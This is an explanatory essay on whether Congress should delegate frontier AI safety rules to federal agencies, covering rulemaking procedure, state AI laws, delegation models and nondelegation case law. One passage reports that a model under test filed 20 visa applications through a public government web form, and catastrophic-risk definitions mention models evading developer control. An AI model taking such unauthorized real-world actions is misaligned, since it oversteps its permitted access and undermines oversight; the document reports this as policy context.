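# Delegating AI safety rulemaking to expert agencies in the United States

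## How federal safety rules are made and where AI rules stand

Congress passes statutes that give federal agencies power over subjects such as cars or medicines, and the agencies write most of the detailed safety rules that companies must follow. Lawyers call this grant of power a delegation. Many proposals for governing the most capable AI systems rely on it. Congress would set the aims in a statute, and an agency would write the technical requirements and revise them as the technology changed.

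### The path of a federal rule

An agency can bind a company only if a statute allows it to, so every rule starts in Congress. For example, the infrastructure law of November 2021 told the Department of Transportation to require automatic emergency braking on new passenger vehicles. This equipment applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect a coming crash and the driver has not reacted. Congress left the speeds, the tests and the deadline to the department, and in practice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the branch that sets car safety standards.

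The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs the next steps. Under its standard procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposal and anyone may comment on it. When the agency issues the final rule, it must explain its reasons and respond to the significant comments. NHTSA published its braking proposal in June 2023 and accepted comments until that August. A rule with large economic effects also goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks its costs, benefits and consistency with the president's policies. OIRA usually reviews the rule before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it issues the final version, and can send a draft back. Presidents set up this review by executive order, and it gives the White House direct influence over the rule's wording.

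NHTSA issued the final braking rule on 9 May 2024, with a compliance deadline of 1 September 2029. Objectors could ask the agency within 45 days to reconsider, or they could sue. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) lists petitions for reconsideration from Toyota, Volkswagen, the carmakers' trade group and others, parts of which NHTSA granted that November. Under the APA, a court can strike down a rule if the agency exceeded the statute, skipped a required step, or acted in a way that was "arbitrary" or "capricious", meaning that it ignored relevant facts or failed to explain its choice. The trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, also sued, filing its *Petition for Review* (2025) in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025, three days before a new president took office.

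Congress can also cancel a new rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Both chambers must pass a resolution by simple majority within a limited period, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. The agency may not then issue substantially the same rule again unless a new statute permits it.

Congress left the braking rule alone, but the change of president unsettled it. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) described carmakers as "in limbo" in April 2026, after the lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration. In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had progressed less than expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign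 group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

Two and a half years passed between the statute and the final rule. If the new deadline stands, nearly ten years will have passed before every new car must comply. This was a fairly easy case because Congress had given a direct order and carmakers were already selling earlier versions of the equipment.

### Legitimacy and competence

A rule can go wrong in two distinct ways, by lacking legitimacy or by lacking competence. It has legitimacy if it rests on enacted law, elected representatives can control the officials who make it, and those officials follow an open procedure that courts can review. It has competence if its makers know enough about the risk and finish soon enough for the rule to matter.

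The braking rule does well on legitimacy. Congress ordered it, the public saw a draft, and opponents could challenge it in court. Its record on competence is mixed, since NHTSA knows a great deal about brakes but still took years. Some of that delay came from the steps that make a rule legitimate, because comment periods, White House review and lawsuits all take time. Legitimacy and competence conflict only partly, though, because agencies also learn from comments. Anyone who wants AI rules to move quickly still has to say which of these steps they would shorten and what they would put in its place.

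### Frontier models, compute thresholds and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Legislators usually decide which models to regulate by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The common threshold is 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, found that figure in recent state laws and a federal draft. Training computation is only a rough measure of danger, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less of it, and a fixed threshold would then miss some capable models.

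These laws address catastrophic risk, broadly the risk that a frontier model contributes to deaths, serious injuries or property damage on a very large scale. California's statute sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also lists the ways this might happen, including expert help with biological or chemical weapons, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The definition excludes biased hiring software and bad medical advice, however much harm they do in total.

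### The position in December 2026

No federal statute regulates the safety of frontier models in general. The closest equivalent is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It directs agencies to build a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on measured ability rather than training computation. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

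The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the scheme misses whatever major developers choose not to submit, and that it could also fall short if the criteria are too narrow or the review too brief. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the order gives no public definition of a covered model, and that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. An executive order is also easy to undo. President Biden signed one on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later.

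The federal government has been less hands-off than the order suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Then in October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications through a public State Department web form. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force of senior officials, responded that all AI companies must report such incidents at once, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the full statement, which cites no statute and specifies no penalty. The task force published no draft and took no comments, so the demand has very little legitimacy as a rule. But the task force issued it the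 day Anthropic made contact, whereas NHTSA took about a year and a half to get from its statute to a proposal.

Federal policy otherwise relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that covers independent audits and safeguards to keep models out of systems they should not access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology, and it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In early December six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors by the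 end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Binding law comes from three states. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use the 10^26 threshold and put the heaviest duties on the largest developers, which in California and New York are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and make decisions about using them internally. Developers must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

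| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

The start dates for New York and Illinois come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law is also the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The states already differ on delegation. California provides for regular recommendations on whether its law's definitions need updating, while New York lets officials write rules, according to the Future of Privacy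 Forum.

Congress has many AI bills and drafts but has enacted none of them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

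The bills of early December would leave stronger state laws in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the rival FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts in the House, and the MONITOR Act in the Senate. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, but they differ a good deal in how much authority they delegate. MONITOR would require a licence before release, while FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing office, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues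 regard as the bill's biggest problem.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which probably helps all three. But Trump can still veto bills, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### The argument for delegation

Suppose Congress does pass a statute. It could write the thresholds, tests and deadlines into the text, or it could leave them to an agency. The argument for leaving them to an agency has five premises:

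1. The facts on which the rules depend change faster than Congress revises statutes.
2. Congress may lawfully hand the updating to an agency.
3. Courts will respect the choices the agency makes.
4. The agency will serve the aims of the statute, and not those of a president or of the industry.
5. The agency can know enough, and act in time.

If all five premises hold, Congress does better to set the aims and delegate the details. All five are needed, because strength in one does little to make up for the failure of another. Excellent engineers don't help an agency if a court voids its rules because Congress didn't clearly give it the power to make them. A legally sound rule can still be worthless if it protects the companies it was supposed to restrain.

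Congress's recent record and the way legislators draft bills both lend some support to the claim about speed. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft of mid-2026, would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation recommend each year whether key definitions needed changing, starting by January 2028. This suggests that its drafters did not expect the definitions to last. But a slow Congress does not imply a fast agency, and the braking rule is a reason not to assume one. The important question is whether the agency can revise a rule sooner than Congress could amend a statute, and still base the revision on good information.

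Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court has ended that practice, so an agency's power to make rules now depends more on how clearly Congress grants it.

The premise about whose aims the agency will serve is the hardest for outsiders to check, because departures from the statute are rarely obvious. NHTSA's technical reason for its two-year delay may well be right, but carmakers had also fought the rule and a new administration had frozen it. The decision alone doesn't show whether the agency had learned something about sensors or had yielded to the White House or the industry. This would be even harder to determine for frontier AI, since far fewer people outside the companies could judge the technical reason.

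The premises behind delegation don't have to hold perfectly, because the alternatives also have faults. If Congress writes specific numbers into a statute, they stay until Congress can agree to change them. State laws can differ from one another, and a later federal statute could override them. Voluntary pledges last only as long as the companies and the president want them to. A doubt about agencies counts against delegation only to the extent that one of these alternatives would do better on the same point.

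## Why a legislature hands decisions to an agency

When Congress legislates on a technical subject, it has to decide how much of the detail to write itself. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) compares this to a firm's decision to make a part or buy it from a supplier. Writing the details takes time and knowledge that legislators may not have. Leaving them to an agency spares Congress that work, but the agency may then pursue something other than what Congress wanted.

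### A model of the choice

Suppose the result of a safety policy is a point on a line, and Congress wants it at 0. A positive number means tighter control of AI developers than Congress intended, and a negative one means looser control. The agency wants the result at *a*. If *a* is 2, its officials are somewhat stricter than Congress.

The result equals the policy plus a shock. The shock represents everything else that affects the result, such as how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. It averages 0 and has variance *s*², so *s* measures the size of a typical shock. The agency learns the shock before it sets policy, but Congress must act without knowing it. For each of them, the loss is the square of the distance between the actual result and the one it wanted, so a miss of 4 is four times as bad as a miss of 2.

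- If Congress writes the policy itself, its best choice is 0. The result then equals the shock, and Congress loses *s*² on average.
- If Congress delegates, the agency sets the policy at *a* minus the shock. The two shocks cancel, the result is always *a*, and Congress loses *a*².

Congress should therefore delegate when *a*² is less than *s*², that is, when the agency's disagreement with Congress (|*a*|) is smaller than the typical error Congress would make on its own (*s*).

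Suppose the shock is equally likely to be +3 or −3, so that *s* is 3. If Congress writes the policy itself, its loss is 9. If it delegates to an agency with *a* = 2, its loss is 4, so it should delegate. If the shock is instead equally likely to be +1 or −1, Congress's loss is 1 when it writes the policy and still 4 when it delegates to the same agency, so it should keep the decision.

Congress can't count on correcting the agency afterward, because the House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree to overturn a rule. An agency can therefore depart from the original bargain as long as one of the three prefers the agency's version. This departure is called agency drift, and *a* is its size in the model.

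### Faster change and limits on discretion

The first premise of the argument for delegation is that the facts change faster than Congress revises statutes. In the model, faster change means a larger *s*. Suppose Congress knows the state of the technology when it passes a statute, and that the technology then shifts each year by a random amount with a variance of 1. After *t* years, the statute's expected loss is *t*. If an agency with *a* = 2 continually adjusted its rule instead, Congress's loss would be 4 at all times, so the statute would do better for the first four years and worse after that. If the yearly variance were 4, the statute would lose its advantage after one year.

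Real agencies revise their rules only occasionally. If Congress revises the statute every ten years and the agency revises its rules every four, the statute in force is on average five years old and the agency's rules are two years old. With a yearly variance of 1, the average loss is 5 under the statute and 6 under the agency, of which 4 comes from the agency's different aims and 2 from its delay. With a yearly variance of 2, the losses are 10 and 8. Faster change favors delegation here only because the agency revises its rules more often than Congress revises the statute.

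Congress can also delegate within limits. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty 2007) models this as a range from −*D* to *D* in which the agency may choose any policy. The table gives Congress's average loss when the agency has *a* = 2 and any limit is set at *D* = 3.

| Shock | Congress writes the policy | Agency chooses between −3 and 3 | Agency chooses freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
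| +3 or −3 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| +6 or −6 | 36 | 9 | 4 |

The limit works very well in the middle row. When the shock is +3, the agency picks a policy of −1 and gets the result it wants, and Congress loses 4. When the shock is −3, the agency wants a policy of 5 but has to stop at 3, so the result is 0. In the bottom row, the same limit stops the agency from fully offsetting either shock, and Congress loses more than twice as much as it would with no limit.

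A statute might let an agency move the 10^26 compute threshold only within a narrow band, to prevent drift. A band that is sensible at the pace of progress its drafters expected could be harmful if progress is twice as fast.

### The ally principle and its exceptions

The closer *a* is to 0, the less the legislature loses by delegating. This implies the ally principle. *Delegating to Enemies* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2012) defines it as the claim that, other things being equal, people delegate more authority to agents who share their preferences. The paper describes the principle as a standard assumption in economics, political science and law, but argues that it fails in many historical cases.

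Gailmard and Patty argue that it might fail because officials have to learn about the shock, which the simple model assumes the agency already knows. Learning takes effort, and much of what officials learn is useful only in that job. An official who studies for years may then lose the post or see the knowledge used for policies they oppose.

Gailmard and Patty's model has two kinds of official. "Slackers" care only about pay, while "zealots" also care about policy. A legislature would prefer expert slackers, because they have no policy agenda of their own. But slackers never become experts, because government pay doesn't reward expertise and they can eventually earn more elsewhere. Zealots will become experts if the legislature gives experts enough discretion to move policy toward what they want. Secure tenure also encourages them, because it gives them longer to benefit from what they have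 learned. A legislature that wants expertise therefore has to accept some disagreement with its officials over policy, an outcome Gailmard and Patty call "politicized competence".

This doesn't completely overturn the ally principle. The legislature could have both expertise and loyalty if the zealots wanted exactly what it wanted, but Gailmard and Patty regard such agreement as exceptional.

Their argument also applies only to skills that are worth more inside the job than outside it, and much expertise in frontier AI is portable. An engineer who can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks is also valuable to AI companies. These engineers would learn the skill anyway, so the agency's main problem is probably keeping them. In the model, experts stay when the extra influence is worth more to them than the pay gap plus an allowance for the cost of learning. If the pay gap is wide, keeping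 them therefore requires higher salaries or more discretion.

Mathematical models also produce exceptions. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, found that when the world can be in only a limited number of conditions, the ally principle can fail for small changes in a moderately biased agent's aims. The principal may even prefer an amateur. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, had already warned that few models went beyond a core set of standard assumptions. The ally principle is best treated as a tendency, so the historical record is important.

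### Avoiding blame

Legislators care about reelection as well as results, and delegation can help them get reelected. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod has long argued that delegation lets members of Congress stay silent about the costs and benefits of regulation, which cuts the link between their votes and the law.

Epstein and O'Halloran contrast airline safety with taxes. Legislators get no credit when planes land safely but face intense scrutiny after a crash, so Congress has good reason to leave airline safety to an agency. Tax law lets legislators grant valuable breaks to particular industries, so Congress writes it in great detail despite the work involved.

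*Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* (Lavertu, 2013) found that Congress delegates less on issues that get more public attention. This is evidence against blame avoidance as the main motive, which should lead Congress to delegate most on issues that are contested and in the public eye. The study combined Epstein and O'Halloran's data on 247 laws with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. By one measure, laws on low-attention issues had 48 percent more delegating provisions than laws on high-attention issues. Lavertu also found no systematic research showing that conflict among legislators generally leads to more delegation.

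Lavertu favors the explanation that organized interests may welcome delegation when they expect the public to stop paying attention, because they can then lobby the agency with less opposition. During the passage of the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010, one industry lobbyist estimated that the law settled at most a quarter of the details. The Consumer Bankers Association stopped lobbying Congress well before the vote to prepare for the fight over the rules. Lavertu's data don't record what interest groups expected, so this part of the account is more speculative.

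As with airline safety, legislators will get little credit for preventing an AI catastrophe. But Epstein and O'Halloran also assumed that failures in airline safety are easy to see, which makes the agency easy to monitor. An inadequate safeguard on a frontier model could go unnoticed for a long time. Congress would therefore have the same motive to delegate AI safety, but would find it much harder to check how well the agency was doing.

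### What Congress has delegated

Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, used text searches and a database of agencies' regulatory activity to examine significant federal laws from 1947 to 2016. More than 99 percent of these laws delegated some power to agencies, and the number of agencies that received power from each law rose over time.

Those grants usually give agencies a modest amount of freedom. Epstein and O'Halloran used summaries in Congressional Quarterly to study 257 major laws from 1947 to 1992. On average, 28 percent of a law's main provisions gave the executive branch discretion. After they deducted for constraints such as spending caps, required hearings and expiry dates, the average discretion score was 18 percent. The share of provisions that delegated stayed roughly level over the period, while the constraints increased.

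Clouser McCann and Shipan counted 25 laws with no delegation, many of them on taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage. Their figure implies that most of the laws they studied do delegate something. The laws that gave agencies the most discretion tended to deal with defense, health and the environment.

Both quantities in the model seem to matter in practice. Discretion was about 4 percentage points lower, roughly a fifth of the average, when different parties controlled the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress. This fits the ally principle. Discretion was also higher on more complex subjects, which fits the role of *s*. But Epstein and O'Halloran measured complexity mainly by how many hearings a committee held, and committees also hold hearings because a subject is controversial. Lavertu's measure of public attention predicted delegation much better than divided government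 did, so disagreement between the branches is at most part of the explanation.

Federal laws on different subjects, such as taxes and air pollution, are hard to compare, so Huber and Shipan (2002), in *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, compared laws on one subject. They collected all the bills affecting recipients of Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, that US states enacted over two years. They measured a statute's detail by its length, reasoning that a longer law usually leaves an agency fewer choices. Their book, *Deliberate Discretion?*, also includes a parallel test across 19 parliamentary democracies.

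According to Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, a set of graduate students' notes with no guarantee of accuracy, the book concludes that politicians allow less discretion when they disagree with the bureaucracy and when the legislature has more capacity to write detailed laws. They allow more when the subject is technical or when they have other ways to control officials. The length of a statute is a crude measure of discretion, since a long statute can also contain a long list of powers. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* gives some support using a newer method, a computer analysis of the grammar of state laws. It found that legislation became more detailed after reforms that made agencies more independent.

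The finding about capacity is probably the most relevant to AI. Boushey and McGrath (2016) argue that a professional legislature can choose what to delegate and keep control of policy, while part-time state legislatures that face a professional executive delegate more out of need. They class Congress as professional, but on frontier AI it may be closer to a part-time legislature than its overall resources suggest.

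### How slowly Congress revises technical law

Congress often leaves a statute unchanged for decades. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) gives the example of a 1976 fisheries law, which an agency used in 2020 to make fishing boats pay for the federal observers they carried. The law's drafters had never faced the question of whether boats should pay. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, which ended Chevron deference when it decided the case.

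Schwartz (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs*, submitted a report by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. According to the report, Congress often gives programs temporary authority so that it will have to review them, then lets the expiration date pass. By 2025, Congress had gone more than two decades without comprehensively renewing the State Department's authority. The department kept operating, so Congress faced little pressure to act.

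Most statutes that delegate rulemaking to agencies set no date for the law to expire or for the agency to review its rule. Bull (2025), in *The Once and Future Legislature*, examined the statutes that agencies cited for their major rules in 2014 and 2018. About 5 percent had an expiry date, and about 10 percent required the agency to review its rule within a set time. Some of the laws were nearly a century old.

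Congress is also short of technical staff. The Bipartisan Policy Center's report found that spending on congressional staff and research had not kept pace with the growth of the executive branch and of lobbying, and that committees had shifted from developing policy to overseeing agencies. The shortage could get worse. *A year after Loper Bright, Congress has failed to step up* (2025), an opinion piece in The Hill by a former congressional staffer, says a House spending bill proposed cutting the Government Accountability Office by half and the Library of Congress by a tenth. This would have removed more than 1,000 expert posts from two bodies that do much of Congress's auditing and research. The piece also quotes Justice Elena Kagan's remark that on AI, Congress "can hardly see a week into the future".

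Hiring more staff would help, but it wouldn't fix the difference in incentives that Epstein and O'Halloran describe. A committee that masters a subject still has to get its proposal through the full chamber, which may rewrite it. An agency's rule takes effect without a vote in Congress, so the agency has more reason to learn the subject well.

### When Congress writes the details itself

Bull mainly argues that Congress could be much more specific if it wanted to. About half the statutory provisions in his sample were at least moderately specific about the goal of regulation, about half were that specific about whom it covered, and just over a third were that specific about how strict the rules could be. Bull concludes that Congress is vague by choice. He writes for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a legal group that campaigns against broad delegation, but the Bipartisan Policy Center also reports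 that laws on finance and health care are often very detailed. The report's co-chairs, two former senators, add that legislators sometimes keep the language vague because it makes compromise easier.

Some statutes are good examples of detailed lawmaking. In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio and dictated the exact words of the warning on each pack. Bull's best example is the statute on energy efficiency standards for products. It requires the "maximum improvement in energy efficiency" that is technically feasible and economically justified, and lists the factors the Department of Energy must weigh in deciding what is justified.

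Congress can also move quickly. About ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it enacted an aviation security law that created a federal agency to screen passengers. The law delegated a great deal to the new agency, but it also set detailed requirements. The most precise one gave airports until the end of 2002 to have enough explosive-detection equipment to screen all checked bags. A year after passing the law, Congress had to give some airports more time.

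Bull's figures are weaker evidence against delegation than they first appear. He counts a provision as moderately specific if it tells an agency to prevent "unreasonable risks", which still leaves the agency to work out most of the rule. Less than 8 percent of provisions set a number for a rule's goal, coverage or strictness. Bull accepts that Congress should rarely set standards that depend on technical fact-finding. He wants Congress to decide how to trade off costs and benefits, and agencies to work out the numbers. This supports clearer delegation of AI rules, with agencies still doing the technical work.

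Writing a detailed statute doesn't guarantee good policy. Epstein and O'Halloran cite the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, in which Congress set rates product by product and industries supplied many of the numbers.

A better objection to the premise is that Congress already revisits some subjects every year. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the Armed Services and Appropriations committees pass legislation annually, and that agencies pay attention to their wishes as a result. Congress could attach a yearly update of AI thresholds to one of those bills. This might work for a few numbers, but it would work less well for a long test procedure, and each update would have to compete with everything else in the bill. The first premise is therefore accurate about how Congress usually behaves, but it doesn't show that Congress can't keep up.

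### Changing aims and uncertain experts

In the simple model, the agency's aims are fixed and known. But a new president can change them, and losses in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose *a* is 3 under one president and −3 under the next. The average is 0, which would mean perfect agreement with Congress, yet Congress loses 9 under each president. If *s* is 2, Congress would lose only 4 by writing the policy itself.

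Laussel and Long (2019) studied a similar problem, in which voters set limits on a future politician without knowing that politician's aims. They found that the range of permitted choices should be wider when voters are less certain about the world, and narrower when they are less certain about the politician's aims. Both kinds of uncertainty are large for AI regulation, so the theory doesn't settle how much discretion Congress should give an agency. It does suggest that keeping the agency's aims steady would make broader discretion safer.

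The model also assumes that the agency sees the shock perfectly. Let *u*² be the part of the variance that even the agency can't see. Congress's expected loss from delegating is then *a*² + *u*², so delegation is better for Congress only when *a*² is less than *s*² − *u*². With *s* = 3 and *a* = 2, delegation is no longer better once *u*² reaches 5. The benefit of delegation depends on how much more the agency knows than Congress, and a subject can be highly uncertain without the agency knowing any more than Congress does.

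Rapid progress in AI may raise *u*² almost as fast as *s*², because even developers often learn what a new model can do only by testing it. An agency without access to those tests might predict little better than Congress. Congress can change this by giving the agency the power to demand test results and the money to run its own tests.

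## How much power Congress may hand over and how clearly it must say so

Congress may want to let an agency demand test results and change thresholds, but a court can strike down that grant of power or read it more narrowly than Congress intended. The second premise of the argument for delegation, that Congress may lawfully leave the updating to an agency, therefore depends on two legal doctrines.

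Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give an agency its legislative power, all of which Article I of the Constitution vests in Congress. A court will strike down a statute that does so, however clearly it is written. The major questions doctrine requires clear authority in the statute when an agency claims a new and very consequential power. If a court finds none, it rejects the agency's claim but leaves the statute in force.

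If an agency loses under the major questions doctrine, Congress can pass a new statute that grants the same power in plain words. If the agency loses under the nondelegation doctrine, plain words don't help, and Congress has to make more of the decisions itself. A statute that openly let an agency do whatever it liked about AI would be clear enough for the major questions doctrine but would lack the limits that the nondelegation doctrine requires.

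### The intelligible-principle test

The Supreme Court adopted its nondelegation test in 1928, in a case about tariffs. Congress had set import duties and let the president raise or lower them by up to half to offset differences between production costs at home and abroad. The justices upheld the law because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for the president to follow.

The Supreme Court most recently stated the test in full in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, in June 2025. A court asks whether Congress has made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. It also asks whether judges and the public could tell if the agency had strayed from either. Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. It can let an agency define a narrow technical term, such as a type of grain elevator, with almost no instructions, but it must give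 much more guidance on decisions that affect the whole national economy. Rules for frontier AI would probably be closer to the second case.

The Court has found only two violations, both in 1935. The table sets them beside some of the grants that it has upheld.

| Year | Power granted | Guidance from Congress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Ban the transport of certain petroleum products | None on whether, when or how | Struck down |
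| 1935 | Approve "codes of fair competition" for any industry | General aims, such as expanding the economy | Struck down |
| 1943 | License radio broadcasters | The "public interest" | Upheld |
| 1944 | Set natural gas rates | Rates must be "just and reasonable" | Upheld |
| 1991 | Ban new drugs temporarily | A ban must be necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard" | Upheld |
| 2001 | Set air quality standards | Standards must be "requisite to protect the public health" | Upheld |
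| 2025 | Charge phone companies for subsidy programs | The amount must be "sufficient" for programs the statute describes | Upheld |

The Court has upheld some phrases that look nearly meaningless on their own, reading them in the context of the rest of the statute. In the 1943 case, it found that the broadcasting statute's purpose and other requirements gave "public interest" a narrower meaning than the general welfare. The code-making statute it struck down in 1935 had no comparable context and covered trade and industry throughout the country.

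### Air pollution and new drugs

*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) is the closest precedent for technical standards that have to change. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on common pollutants and review them every five years. Congress supplied no numbers, but required limits "requisite" to protect public health. A lower court had ruled that the EPA lacked any principle for deciding how much pollution was too much, since ozone may do some harm at any level above zero. The Supreme Court read "requisite" to mean no higher or lower than necessary and held that this was enough guidance.

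An agency that set a compute threshold would face much the same difficulty, because there is probably no amount of training computation below which every model is safe. The agency would have to judge how much risk to accept. Under *Whitman*, Congress can leave that judgment to the agency as long as the statute states what the threshold is for. The Court also held that if a statute sets no limits on an agency's power, the agency can't fix the problem by adopting its own, so Congress would have to put the limits in the AI statute itself.

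*Touby v. United States* (1991) is the better guide to emergencies. In the early 1980s chemists were slightly altering banned drugs to make new ones, which stayed legal until the government finished its usual six-to-twelve-month process for banning a drug. In 1984 Congress let the attorney general ban a new drug for a year, with one possible extension of six months. The attorney general had to find that the ban was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, consider three factors about the drug's abuse and its risk to health, and give 30 days' notice. A couple prosecuted for making a drug called Euphoria argued that Congress had given away its power to define crimes. The Court unanimously upheld the statute. It did not decide whether Congress must give more guidance than usual when criminal penalties are involved, because it thought these restrictions would be enough in any case.

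A power to halt dangerous AI models, like the one in the proposed SAFE AI Act, could follow this pattern closely. Congress would name the hazard, list what the official must consider, and make the order expire. The 30 days' notice is harder to copy, because users can do a lot of damage with a released model in a month. If Congress dropped the notice, it could compensate with a shorter time limit or a quick hearing afterward. The law would then differ a little more from the one the Court approved, but would probably still be upheld.

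### A statute for changing technology

*Consumers' Research* is more recent than either case and deals directly with technological change. Congress requires phone companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor and rural households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much they pay. The nonprofit Consumers' Research argued that the payments were a tax and that Congress had to set a rate or a cap.

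The Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling on what the FCC may collect. A person asked to order sufficient food for five people hasn't followed instructions if they order 500 pizzas. The statute also describes what the money must be sufficient for. The FCC may subsidize only services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use, and only for the groups that Congress named. Kagan added that a numerical cap may not limit an agency in practice. A law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would have satisfied the challengers while leaving the agency free to do almost anything.

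The passage most relevant to AI concerns the statute's description of universal service as an "evolving level" of service, which the FCC must update as technology advances. The challengers said this let the FCC redefine its own job. Kagan replied that such an instruction was almost inevitable. If Congress had promised a landline in every home, the program would have become obsolete. The FCC could change which services it funded because the criteria for choosing them stayed the same. By the same reasoning, Congress could specify the dangers that AI rules must address and let an agency revise the tests and thresholds.

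The decision is a narrower victory for delegation than the vote suggests. The Court declined to rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional" services outside the main criteria. It also treated the criteria as binding conditions, although the statute tells the FCC only to "consider" them and the FCC had long weighed them against each other. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, accused the majority of rewriting the law to save it. If an AI statute gave an agency a long list of factors to balance, courts might likewise treat them as binding conditions, leaving the agency with less freedom than Congress intended. An analysis on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that all three main opinions stress context and proportion between the guidance Congress gives and the power it delegates, and that lower courts may develop both ideas further.

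### The democratic case against delegation

Gorsuch's dissent, which Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, contains the most forceful recent version of the democratic objection. He argues that voters can see who is responsible for a tax rate when Congress sets it, because every member has to defend a vote on it. But if Congress tells an agency to collect whatever is sufficient, members can take credit for rural internet service and blame the agency for the charge on phone bills.

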